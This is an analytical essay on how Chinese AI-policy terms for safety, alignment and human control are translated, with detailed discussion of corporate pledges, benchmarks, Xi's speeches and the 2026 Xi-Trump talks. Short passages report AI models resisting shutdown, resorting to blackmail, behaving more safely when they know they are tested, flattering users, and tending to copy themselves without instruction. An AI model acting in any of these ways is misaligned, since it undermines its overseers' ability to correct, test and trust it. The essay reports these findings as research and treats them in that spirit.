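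Clark was struck by "almost a 1:1 overlap" between these risks and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for. The overlap is real and doesn't depend on how *anquan* is translated, because a test of self-replication concerns the same danger in either language. Clark noticed that the researchers had also left out any test of obedience to Party doctrine, and added that many Chinese companies do run such tests.

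The study supports the more modest claim in the body of the newsletter, that Chinese and Western researchers partly agree on what to study, but "China" in the headline is too broad. A laboratory's research agenda is weak evidence of what the government wants or of what companies do before they release a model. This laboratory found serious weaknesses in models from companies that had signed the pledge. Clark's headline and testimony are compatible because the headline is based on what scientists measured and the testimony on what a company released.

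### Red-teaming and red lines

Later work by the pledge's drafters is the best guide to what they meant by red-teaming. CAICT's 人工智能安全治理研究报告 ("AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report"), published in January 2026, describes specialists planning attacks from an opponent's point of view and trying them on a model, including over long conversations and with images. Western companies use the same method. The attackers try to make the model leak information, evade ethical norms or break through 底线红线, literally "bottom lines and red lines".

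CAICT's advice on setting these "red lines" suggests that they cover ordinary compliance matters, though an English reader who knows the Seoul commitments might take them for catastrophic dangers. Its example is Alibaba, which sets compliance requirements on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. CAICT treats 前沿风险, "frontier risks", separately, using the example of OpenAI's framework for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. The same report also uses 红线 in the stronger sense, for the limits on AI behaviour that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists called for in Shanghai in July 2025.

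CAICT divides testing in a similar way. It presents AIIA's main test for AI models, the AI Safety Benchmark, under the heading of content security. When the benchmark began, its more than a million test items fell into three broad categories: red lines, data security and social ethics. CAICT's next heading, on dangerous capabilities, covers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American evaluation group METR. So red-teaming in the two countries was the same activity with different priorities. Western companies also test for offensive or illegal content, but that isn't what they mean by a "severe threat".

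The term "pre-deployment testing" can cause the same confusion. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, describes China's testing requirements for consumer products as stronger than any in the United States. The requirements are strict, but the main compulsory tests are those in the generative AI standard, and a company can pass them without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

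Version 2.0 of the benchmark keeps a section on content and adds a separate one for frontier risks, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes as a significant expansion. The institution that drafted the pledge now tests for both kinds of *anquan* under one title, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the pledge's writers use the word to mean only censorship.

### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

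Zhipu signed both pledges, so it is a useful check on how much the translation matters. At the Seoul summit, it was the only Chinese company to join the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), although the organisers had approached others. Those commitments were written in English first, so Zhipu's promise there doesn't depend on how *anquan* is translated.

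The promise is also much more demanding than the Chinese pledge. Companies have to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and what they will do if a model approaches that point. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they will "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they can't sufficiently reduce. The "baselines" in the Chinese pledge have to suit actual needs, and no company promises to stop developing or deploying a model.

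CAICT calls the Seoul document 前沿人工智能安全承诺 and its own 人工智能安全承诺, so the names differ only in the word for "frontier" (前沿). It summarises the Seoul signatories' promise as completing specified tests before release, and leaves out the limits and the promise to stop. A Chinese reader would therefore think the two pledges more alike than they are, as a reader of Singer's summary might.

A different understanding of "safety" does not seem to have been the main problem with the Chinese companies' commitments. Zhipu had accepted the English meaning in an English text, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the July 2025 reissue, found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu included, had fulfilled them. Only three Chinese companies had signed by early 2025, far fewer than Singer had hoped for. In 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes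 to China*, a podcast about a two-week visit, reported that they had still not published their frameworks for frontier risks.

The podcast's host guesses that Chinese companies regard standards as the government's job and would consider it overstepping to publish their own. This is plausible, given how often companies and regulators talk to each other in China, but Zhipu had promised to publish one. Law also partly explains the difference from American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

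### What the signatories had published by 2026

CAICT followed up on the Chinese pledge by asking the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. The people running the pledge therefore knew what Western companies published about catastrophic risk and were willing to use it as an example.

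In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, and by January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22. According to CAICT, the disclosures cover safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in summer 2025. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek had changed its position, because the full text of the July framework names CnAISDA's members as its initiators and does not list companies.

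The examples in CAICT's report suggest what signatories mean by *anquan* when they describe their own work. Tencent has a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities in 30 kinds of AI software. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Ant Group has built a 安全围栏 ("safety fence") around its financial assistant. The fence includes software that recognises a user's intentions and mood and detects when a conversation is approaching a 底线 ("bottom line"). An English speaker would probably call the first two examples "security" and the third a content filter.

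The report is well informed about more extreme dangers, but most of its examples are foreign. It describes one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of trials. An exception is *Evaluation Faking* (2025), which found that some reasoning models behave more safely when they are being tested. The Cognitive Revolution lists it among Chinese safety papers. The tests that CAICT recommends for models that deceive their developers come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups, and CAICT doesn't credit any of the pledge's signatories with such a test.

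Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety evaluation results alongside a model release in the past year, according to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review. Because "safety evaluation" is a broad term, fewer than five may have published results on weapons or loss of control. The Cognitive Revolution also found Chinese safeguards weaker than the best American ones, but suggested that much of the gap would disappear if the comparison left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

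People abroad still cite the pledge as evidence of Chinese concern. In February 2026 China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had highlighted the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies alongside TC260's governance framework. The 17 companies had promised safety teams, tests and disclosure, and there has been some progress on those promises. Readers who know the Seoul commitments may wrongly assume from the news report that the companies had also set limits on catastrophic risk. The Chinese companies that did agree to set such limits made that commitment in English, and had published no limits by the summer of 2026.

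## "Alignment" in Chinese

对齐 (*duiqi*), the standard Chinese term for AI alignment, is much easier to translate than *anquan* (安全). The first character means to match and the second means even or level, so the word can describe the edges of two boards or a column of text. Chinese office workers, especially at technology companies, also use it for getting colleagues to agree. Someone who wants to 对齐一下 ("line up a bit") before a meeting is checking that everyone understands the plan the same way, much as an English-speaking manager might say "let's get aligned".

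Colleagues can align by each adjusting to the other, but in AI, people usually assume that humans stay as they are and engineers change the machine. The LessWrong wiki's *AI alignment* explains the English term by comparing it to pointing a rocket in a particular direction, which suggests a target. The Chinese word instead suggests two things side by side.

### The technical term and its compounds

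The technical sense of 对齐 probably came from English. CAICT's 2018 white paper recommended improving "the consistency of AI with human values", in DigiChina's translation, so 对齐 may not yet have been the usual word. By June 2023 it was familiar enough to appear in the name of a full-day forum in Beijing, AI安全与对齐 ("AI Safety and Alignment"). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as well as Chinese universities, and Sam Altman asked Chinese researchers to contribute to technical work on alignment.

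Chinese researchers would often have met the English word first. Brian Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese and Western AI researchers attend the same conferences, and that most Chinese papers appear only in English, sometimes with a Chinese blog post summarizing them.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| 对齐 | line up | alignment |
| 价值对齐 | line up values | value alignment |
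| 超级对齐 | super line-up | superalignment |
| 目标错位 | goals out of place | goal misalignment |
| 符合 | conform to | conform to, be in line with, be aligned with |

价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*) is the most common compound in writing on ethics. *放心与放大* (Yang and Li, 2026), a paper by two Fudan University scholars for that year's World AI Conference, defines it as keeping an AI system's goals, behaviour and results consistent with human values. Its term for "consistent" is 一致, an everyday word with no technical connotations.

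超级对齐 (*chaoji duiqi*) copies the English "superalignment", which OpenAI popularized in 2023 as the name of a research team. In *What is superalignment?*, Jonker and McGrath define it as supervising, controlling and governing artificial superintelligence, which they describe as still hypothetical. In both languages, "super" refers to the intelligence of the system, though a newcomer might take it to mean unusually thorough alignment. Chinese writers can also express the idea without the compound. Yang and Li cite a 2025 article by Yan Hongxiu titled 超级智能的价值对齐困惑, roughly "The Puzzle of Value Alignment for Superintelligence".

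The Chinese term for "misalignment" is less settled. *AI教父:AI模型已出现欺骗、撒谎等危险行为* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that current AI models deceive people and try to preserve themselves. The article uses 目标错位 where an English writer would put "goal misalignment". A search of Chinese news for 对齐 could therefore miss an article on that subject.

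### Preferences, approved values and dangerous systems

Chinese researchers use "alignment" for several kinds of work, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another.

The most routine form of alignment is training a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In 2023 Peking University's alignment laboratory released software for a modified version, which it called "safe RLHF" and described as "constrained value alignment". Its model, Beaver, did better on safety measures than Alpaca, another model built on Meta's LLaMA.

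The preferences need not come from users. In a 2025 paper described by Concordia AI, Zhejiang University researchers built a database linking harmful proteins to safe ones and used it to train protein-design models to avoid the harmful ones.

Satisfying people's preferences can also harm them. Yang and Li give the example of flattery (阿谀奉承), which they say has appeared during the alignment of some large language models. A model that has learned to please its users may agree with their mistaken beliefs, which satisfies them on the surface but damages their real interest in knowing the truth.

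Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts "approximate alignment" in the lowest of three layers in a scheme for making advanced AI trustworthy. This layer includes training on examples of good answers. The higher layers cover ways for people to intervene in a system and for the system to reflect on human values. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, finds some of the sorting odd, since RLHF is in the middle layer but resembles techniques in the lowest. A reader who knew only this scheme might think of alignment as a first step that other safety work has to complete.

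Alignment can also mean keeping a model to approved social or political values. An early Chinese example is CValues, which researchers from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published in July 2023 and presented as the first benchmark for the values of Chinese-language models. "Safety" measured how much harmful or risky content a model produced. "Responsibility", which the researchers called a higher requirement, measured whether it offered "positive guidance and humanistic care".

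ChatGPT scored higher than nine Chinese models on safety. An American chatbot would be unlikely to win a test of loyalty to the Party, so the safety part probably covered more ordinary harms. The responsibility part comes closer to enforcing approved values, because somebody has to decide which guidance is positive. The researchers tested only one model on responsibility, ChatPLUG-13B, which did relatively well in environmental science and psychology and worst in social science and law.

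The generative AI standard is much more explicit about whose values count, since it includes 400 questions on socialist core values. The drafters put those questions under *anquan*, but a company could train its model to pass them with the same methods it would use to make the model polite.

By 2026 some Chinese scholars doubted that engineers could settle the matter of values in advance. Yang and Li object to treating alignment as a one-off setting, in which developers encode human values during training and then leave the system to run. They argue that the usual description of alignment assumes that humans have stable values which somebody can extract, and that only the machine has to adjust. They are more sympathetic to an "alliance" (联盟) between humans and machines, which they present as a supplement to alignment. In an alliance both sides change and must keep negotiating, which is rather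 like the office sense of 对齐.

The sense that matters most for catastrophic risk is making sure that a very capable system does not act against people. Ji and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a long survey from a Peking University group that later revised it, include this among four aims, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- robustness, meaning that a system still works in conditions unlike its training
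- interpretability, meaning that people can understand its inner reasoning
- controllability, meaning that its actions and decisions stay under human oversight and open to intervention
- ethicality, meaning that it upholds human norms and values

"Controllability" here refers to human control of AI systems, not to foreign suppliers. Ji and colleagues cite growing concern about whether people can control powerful systems. The survey also covers failures that aren't catastrophic. For example, a biased hiring program could fail on ethicality without threatening anyone's control.

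In a 2025 paper, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether misalignment might lead an AI agent to copy itself without being told to. In one scenario, a sudden rise in demand gave the agent a reason to make a copy; in the other, its operating resources were shrinking. The researchers followed each attempt through four stages: noticing that something needed doing, forming the intention to replicate, making the copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

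Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness (自我意识), but thought this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. Alignment here seems to have yet another meaning, resemblance, which is close to the literal sense of bringing two things level. Resemblance is not obviously a safe goal, and Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness".

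These aims can conflict. When Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no Uyghur cultural programmes, they disappointed the user but stayed within the Party's limits. Their answers did not show whether either model would deceive its developers or resist being switched off.

English usage is no more consistent. The 2024 survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* acknowledges that the exact meaning of "alignment" may differ from one work to another. It contrasts Ji and colleagues, who count robustness as part of alignment, with a 2022 work that treats robustness as a separate safety problem.

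### The Shanghai consensus statement

In July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists issued a statement in Shanghai, in Chinese and English, that uses "alignment" in its strongest sense. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had earlier produced the Venice statement on AI safety as a "global public good".

The Chinese title line on the dialogues' website is 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制，以保障人类福祉. A close translation is "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". The Cognitive Revolution lists the document in English as a statement on "Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems", which lacks the final phrase about well-being but otherwise matches the Chinese almost word for word.

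对齐 needs no explanation here. 人类控制 ("human control") is clearer than 可控 (*kekong*) in the official slogan because it specifies who has control, and it can't be mistaken for control of a supply chain. The omitted phrase sounds more official, since 福祉 ("well-being") also appears in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but omitting it doesn't change what the scientists want people to control.

The English summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* removes most of the remaining doubt. It describes the aim as systems that stay controllable and "aligned with human intentions and values", and states that the discussions were about AI that deceives people or escapes their control. The English statement warns that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia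 AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that previous statements in the series placed such risks mostly in the future.

The signatories asked for proof of safety from the developers of the most advanced systems, red lines for AI behaviour that other countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. These requests do not depend on whether a translator prefers "safety" or "security".

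Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, which drafted the 17 companies' safety pledge. At least some people there evidently understand alignment in the same sense as Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed. Their signatures don't bind CAICT or the companies, though. The only signatory from a Chinese company that develops large models was Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of Stepfun.

The list of signatories also shows that *anquan* is much harder to translate. It gives Hu's position in English as chair of a governance group in the "AI Security, Security and Governance Committee", where one "Security" should presumably have been "Safety".

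### "Aligned" at the UN Security Council

The English word "aligned" doesn't always translate 对齐. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the UN Security Council on AI, mainly about keeping it peaceful, fair and under human control. In Concordia AI's summary, Ma calls for people-centred development, with AI "aligned to shared values of humanity". A specialist could easily take this phrase as an official endorsement of alignment research.

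The verb was more likely 符合 (*fuhe*), "conform to". According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), Ma cited Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese text of the initiative uses 符合 before 全人类共同价值, "the common values of all humanity", which it lists as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. This is an inference from the initiative, not from a Chinese transcript of the speech, but 对齐 would be surprising in such a familiar formula.

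The grammatical subject of the sentence in the initiative is 发展人工智能, "developing AI", so the requirement to conform to these values applies to how countries and developers pursue AI. It doesn't require engineers to build the values into a model. "Aligned" is a good translation of 符合 in ordinary English, but in an article about AI it has a technical meaning that the Chinese verb lacks.

Concordia AI's comments on the speech are about autonomous weapons, arms races and terrorist misuse, and it doesn't mistake the phrase for evidence of work on alignment.

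### Why 对齐 has caused less trouble

There seems to be no documented case of Western readers misjudging a Chinese official or company because of a translation of 对齐. One reason is that the technical sense is recent and researchers working in the two languages share its literature. A translator who finds 对齐 in a paper on language models can write "alignment" without having to choose between two English words, the way they must with *anquan*, and any ambiguity in the Chinese is usually in the English too.

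对齐 also appears less often in the texts where misreading it would matter most. Xi's slogan and the Third Plenum clause use *anquan* or *kekong*, so foreign readers trying to work out what the leaders feared have had little reason to argue about 对齐. A contributor to DigiChina's 2026 forum on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference thought it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment risks as the international AI safety community understands them.

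Translating *anquan* as "security" can make Chinese work on alignment hard to recognize. In 2021 Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six colleagues wrote a paper on keeping artificial general intelligence under control. Logogram counts alignment among the strategies they proposed, but finds parts of the paper confused. The paper's English title refers to "Security Risks", so a reader looking for alignment research might well pass over it.

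A reliable translation still leaves open whose values a system should follow. Zhang Bo has called for international standards that serve all humanity while allowing for different views of ethics. Yang and Li also warn that algorithms can shape public opinion and so help create the consensus that developers then treat as human values.

When a Chinese company announces a well-aligned model, it may mean that users like the model's answers, that the model avoids forbidden political opinions, or that the model doesn't try to escape its developers' control. "Aligned" is the correct English translation in all three cases, so a reader has to look at what the company tested to know which meaning is intended.

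## Chinese leaders on human control and loss of control

One phrase Chinese leaders use about AI, 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), is harder to misread than *anquan* (安全) or *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). The word 人类 ("human") makes clear who has control, as it does in the scientists' Shanghai statement.

The term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", is vaguer. It combines 失, "lose", with 控, "control", and Chinese speakers use it for cars, tempers and epidemics as well as machines. Xi Jinping used both terms in a speech in July 2026, and within weeks an American group was citing the official English translation as evidence that China would cooperate on the dangers of AI.

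### "Always under human control", 2021 to 2026

The phrase appears in the ethical norms for AI that an expert committee under China's science ministry issued in September 2021. Under a heading about controllability and trustworthiness, the norms give people the right to refuse an AI service, stop dealing with an AI system at any time, and halt its operation. The right to halt a system would matter a lot if the system were dangerous. The other two rights are closer to consumer protection. For example, a bank customer who insists on a human clerk is exercising human control in this sense.

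Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats the phrase but makes developers responsible for it. In the same sentence, it calls on them to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to build technology that people can audit, supervise and trace. This is closer to what English-speaking safety researchers mean by control, because people may fail to control a system they cannot predict. However, the sentence does not describe an AI system that resists its developers.

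By 2026 Xi was using the phrase about what governments should do.

| Date | Where | Chinese | English | What control involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | People can refuse an AI service, leave it or halt it |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always remains under human control | Developers make AI explainable and predictable |
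| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | Countries set up laws, monitoring and emergency response |
| September 2026 | Xi to Trump in Washington | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | maintain human management and control of AI technology | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Xi to Trump in Shenzhen | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always remains under human control | China and the United States communicate and coordinate |

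The September wording (quoted by Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026) is a little weaker. It uses 管控 (*guankong*), "to manage and control", which Chinese diplomats often use for disputes. In November Xi used the same word for disagreements with the United States that the two sides could not yet settle. People can manage a dispute without having full command of it. The September sentence also lacks the word "always", although the word appears in the headline of Stan's (2026) report on those talks, *‘Always under human control’*. The phrase in the headline may come from Xi's July speech. Xi returned to the stronger wording in November, so the change was probably not a retreat.

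### Xi's speech at the World AI Conference

Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and the government published the speech in Chinese and English. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) calls, near the end, for improving 防范失控的措施, which the official translators translate as "measures to forestall loss of control".

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but he was speaking about future technologies in general.

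"Loss of control" is an accurate translation and is as ambiguous as the Chinese. The sentence begins with the rapid development of AI technology, so Xi could have meant that the whole field might get out of hand. Arcesati thinks the phrase more probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. An earlier passage in the speech supports this reading, since it calls for AI itself to remain under human control and describes it as a "trusted tool for humanity". But Xi did not mention AI that deceives people, kills them or copies itself.

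The same sentence has a clause on regulation, 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握. 尺度 is a measure or limit, and 把握尺度 means to judge how far to go. Xi seems to have been telling regulators to avoid doing too much as well as too little. In the official English, oversight should be "precise and effective", which loses the hint that regulators might overdo it.

*Anquan* appears nine times in the speech. The translators mostly translated it as "security", and used "safe" or "safety" only in a paragraph praising China's record.

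| Chinese | Official English | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | "How to ensure security" | Asked about algorithms that take part in decisions |
| 确保安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | The English of the old rules on bank computers |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | 底线 is a bottom line |
| 泛化国家安全概念 | "overstretching the national security concept" | Something countries should oppose |
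| 发展和安全并重 | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | The Chinese gives development and *anquan* equal weight |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | 可靠 is "reliable" |

The English account of the speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also uses "secure and controllable" and "line of security". The surrounding text is about monitoring, emergencies and malicious use, though an English reader who remembered the dispute over bank computers might think Xi was talking about American software. The translators may have preferred "security" because the same paragraph ends by attacking countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Xi uses the same Chinese word when he discusses dangerous technology and in what looks like a complaint about American trade restrictions, and translating it as "safety" in the first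 case would have hidden the connection.

The English in the fifth row departs most seriously from the Chinese. 发展和安全并重 is a standard Party formula for balancing two aims. The English turns it into a statement that China puts great emphasis on one of them, so a foreign reader would think Xi more cautious than a Chinese listener would.

Searching the English text for "alignment" is also misleading. The word occurs once, in a call for countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, where it translates 对接 ("connect" or "dock"). Xi comes closest to AI alignment in the technical sense in a passage on respect for different civilisations, where he says that people must shape the values of AI (人工智能的价值观) with humanity's common values. This goes further than the 2023 initiative, which applied those values only to the development of AI. But Xi's concern is that AI might erode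 national cultures, not that a system with the wrong values might act against people.

News reports narrowed the speech further through editing, not translation. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted Xi as calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response "in order to ... ensure AI is always under human control". The ellipsis omits the first two of the sentence's three purposes, which were strengthening the line of security and preventing abuse and malicious use. As a result, the measures seem intended only to prevent loss of control over AI.

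### Three quotations in MIRI's memo

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and wants governments to agree not to build it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from July, quotes Chinese officials and scientists to answer the common objection that China would never join such an agreement. MIRI presents the quotations as demonstrating a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

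The memo begins with Xi's speech in the official English translation. According to MIRI, Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". This is a reasonable interpretation of 失控, but it is stronger than the original because it makes AI the actor. Xi spoke only of measures to prevent a loss of control. MIRI also cut the clause about judging the limits of regulation, which is relevant to how much regulation Xi might accept.

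The order of the quotations matters more, because MIRI puts Xi's call for a "consensus-based global governance framework" directly after the warning about loss of control, which makes the framework look like Xi's answer to that danger. In the speech, the framework belongs to a separate point about the United Nations, technical standards and help for developing countries, and its stated purpose is to let the technology benefit humanity. Xi did not ask for rules on dangerous AI in that part of the speech, though such a framework could include them.

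The second quotation comes from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who addressed the Security Council on AI in July 2023. MIRI takes the English from the website of China's UN mission. Zhang wanted to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". The Chinese phrase is almost certainly 脱缰野马, a set phrase for a horse that has slipped its reins. Chinese speakers use it for anything unruly, such as house prices, so on its own the image suggests general disorder.

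Zhang's next remarks are more specific and cover several dangers. "Autonomous machine killing" concerns weapons that act alone. The request that humans be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" concerns control of AI systems, whether military or not. "Risks beyond human control" falls somewhere in between, since it describes the risks as beyond control, and that could also be true of a financial panic. Of the three quotations, this one supports MIRI best, because an ambassador who asks for a stop button has at least considered that someone might need to stop an AI system and be unable to.

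Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also spoke of human control in the 2025 speech to the Security Council. Because the council deals with peace and war, "human control" there will often mean control of weapons, and the term may not apply in the same way to chatbots or research systems.

The third quotation is from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025. MIRI's source is a video from the American broadcaster C-SPAN, so the English is probably a live interpreter's. One phrase, "under the framework of the United Nations and its core", sounds hastily translated. It presumably conveys the usual Chinese position that the UN should be at the core of global governance, but small details of wording in such a text are weak evidence of exactly what Ding said.

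Ding warned that "reckless competition among countries" would bring a "gray rhino", which MIRI correctly explains as a blatant, severe and ignored threat. Chinese officials borrowed the term (灰犀牛) from the American writer Michele Wucker and have often used it for financial dangers such as bad debt. Competition among countries might lead to AI escaping human control, but it might also lead to a war or a wave of cyberattacks. Ding's other image, AI as a Pandora's box, doesn't specify the danger either. The quotation is better evidence that Ding wanted international rules than that Ding feared rogue AI.

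Xi also compared AI to a horse, though a tamer one than Zhang's wild horse. He called it a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. The official English translation has a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability". Neither man wanted to halt AI development, which is roughly what MIRI is asking for.

The quotations MIRI chose also hide a difference between what officials and scientists say. The memo's only explicit references to human extinction or existential risk come from scholars. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council, also in July 2023, that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. Zhang, speaking for the government, mentioned only killing machines and the stop button. Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao have influence in Beijing, but they cannot make commitments on China's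 behalf.

The memo also switches between "security" and "safety" without comment. MIRI quotes the 2023 initiative on AI "development, security, and governance", then says that in 2025 China renewed its call for a "safety governance framework". The Chinese word is presumably *anquan* both times. MIRI left out the initiative's sentence on human control, which would have supported its argument better than the passages it quoted.

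China's own rules are more modest than its leaders' statements, since the compulsory tests for chatbots still don't cover loss of control. The quotations show that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss AI's dangers with other countries, but they are much weaker evidence that China would accept a halt, which none of the quoted officials proposed.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI 安全 risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control (防范人工智能安全风险，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions keeping AI under human control, and translates 安全风险 as "security risks". Euronews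 used "safety" in its headline the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Americans emphasised different things. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

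| Phrase | Chinese readout | Xinhua's English | American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| always under human control | 始终处于人类控制之下, said by Xi | "always remains under human control" | Not in the remarks reported |
| AI security or safety risks | 人工智能安全风险, said by Xi | "security risks" | Not in the remarks reported |
| joint guardrails | Absent | Absent | Trump |
| humans involved in military decisions | Absent | Absent | Bessent |
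| super intelligence | 超级智能, in Trump's remarks only | "super intelligence", in Trump's remarks only | The US government's term for AI |

The two guardrail accounts may not conflict, since Trump could have been describing Xi's "communication and coordination" in more American terms. But "guardrails" suggests limits on what people may do with AI, while in the Chinese wording the two governments commit only to talking and working together.

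The military agreement is harder to verify. Many outlets reported it, but their stories rely on Bessent's account. AsiaOne, for example, carried the same Reuters story as Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

Chinese officials do not usually hide agreements of this kind. When Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Central Television was still reporting this in October 2026, in *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), with the words 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The silence about Shenzhen therefore raises some doubt. The leaders may have discussed the subject without agreeing on a text, or Bessent may have been giving a military interpretation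 of Xi's general remark about human control.

Bessent's statement is also weaker than it might seem. In the version quoted by The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. This covers far more decisions than the nuclear agreement did, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. China Central Television described a case, first reported by CNN, in which an American analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship. Humans were involved throughout, but the US military was still preparing to board the ship because of the mistake when an officer rechecked the intelligence.

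English coverage quickly lost the distinction between human involvement and human control. One headline for Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, uses "in charge". Another headline for the same article refers only to "major military strikes" and adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Nobody had translated the terms by then, except perhaps the interpreters at the meeting.

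### "Super intelligence" and 超级智能

English-speaking researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, but in September 2026 the US government began using "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. China Central Television reported that Trump ordered the change on 29 September because "artificial" suggests something fake. That explanation doesn't work well in Chinese, because the 人工 in 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") means made or done by people. For example, callers to a Chinese bank ask for 人工 when they want to speak to a person.

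Chinese journalists translated the American term as 超级智能, which is also the Chinese word for superintelligence as researchers use the term. Two months before Trump's order, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University had used it in the title of a report on the risks of a superintelligent age. The term is now ambiguous in both languages, though of the two governments, only the American one has adopted the wider meaning.

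The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had both agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sputnik reported the claim in Chinese. But China Central Television presented the new name as Trump's own decision and continued to call the talks between the two governments 人工智能对话, an "artificial intelligence dialogue". In the November readout, Xi still said 人工智能.

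The Chinese readouts of Trump's remarks did change. According to the September readout, Trump called 人工智能 important to humanity's future. According to the November one, he proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能. A Chinese reader who missed the American renaming could easily think that Trump wanted to build superhuman machines together with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) could similarly lead English readers to think that the two governments had arranged talks specifically about machines smarter than people, when the agenda was AI's risks and benefits in general.

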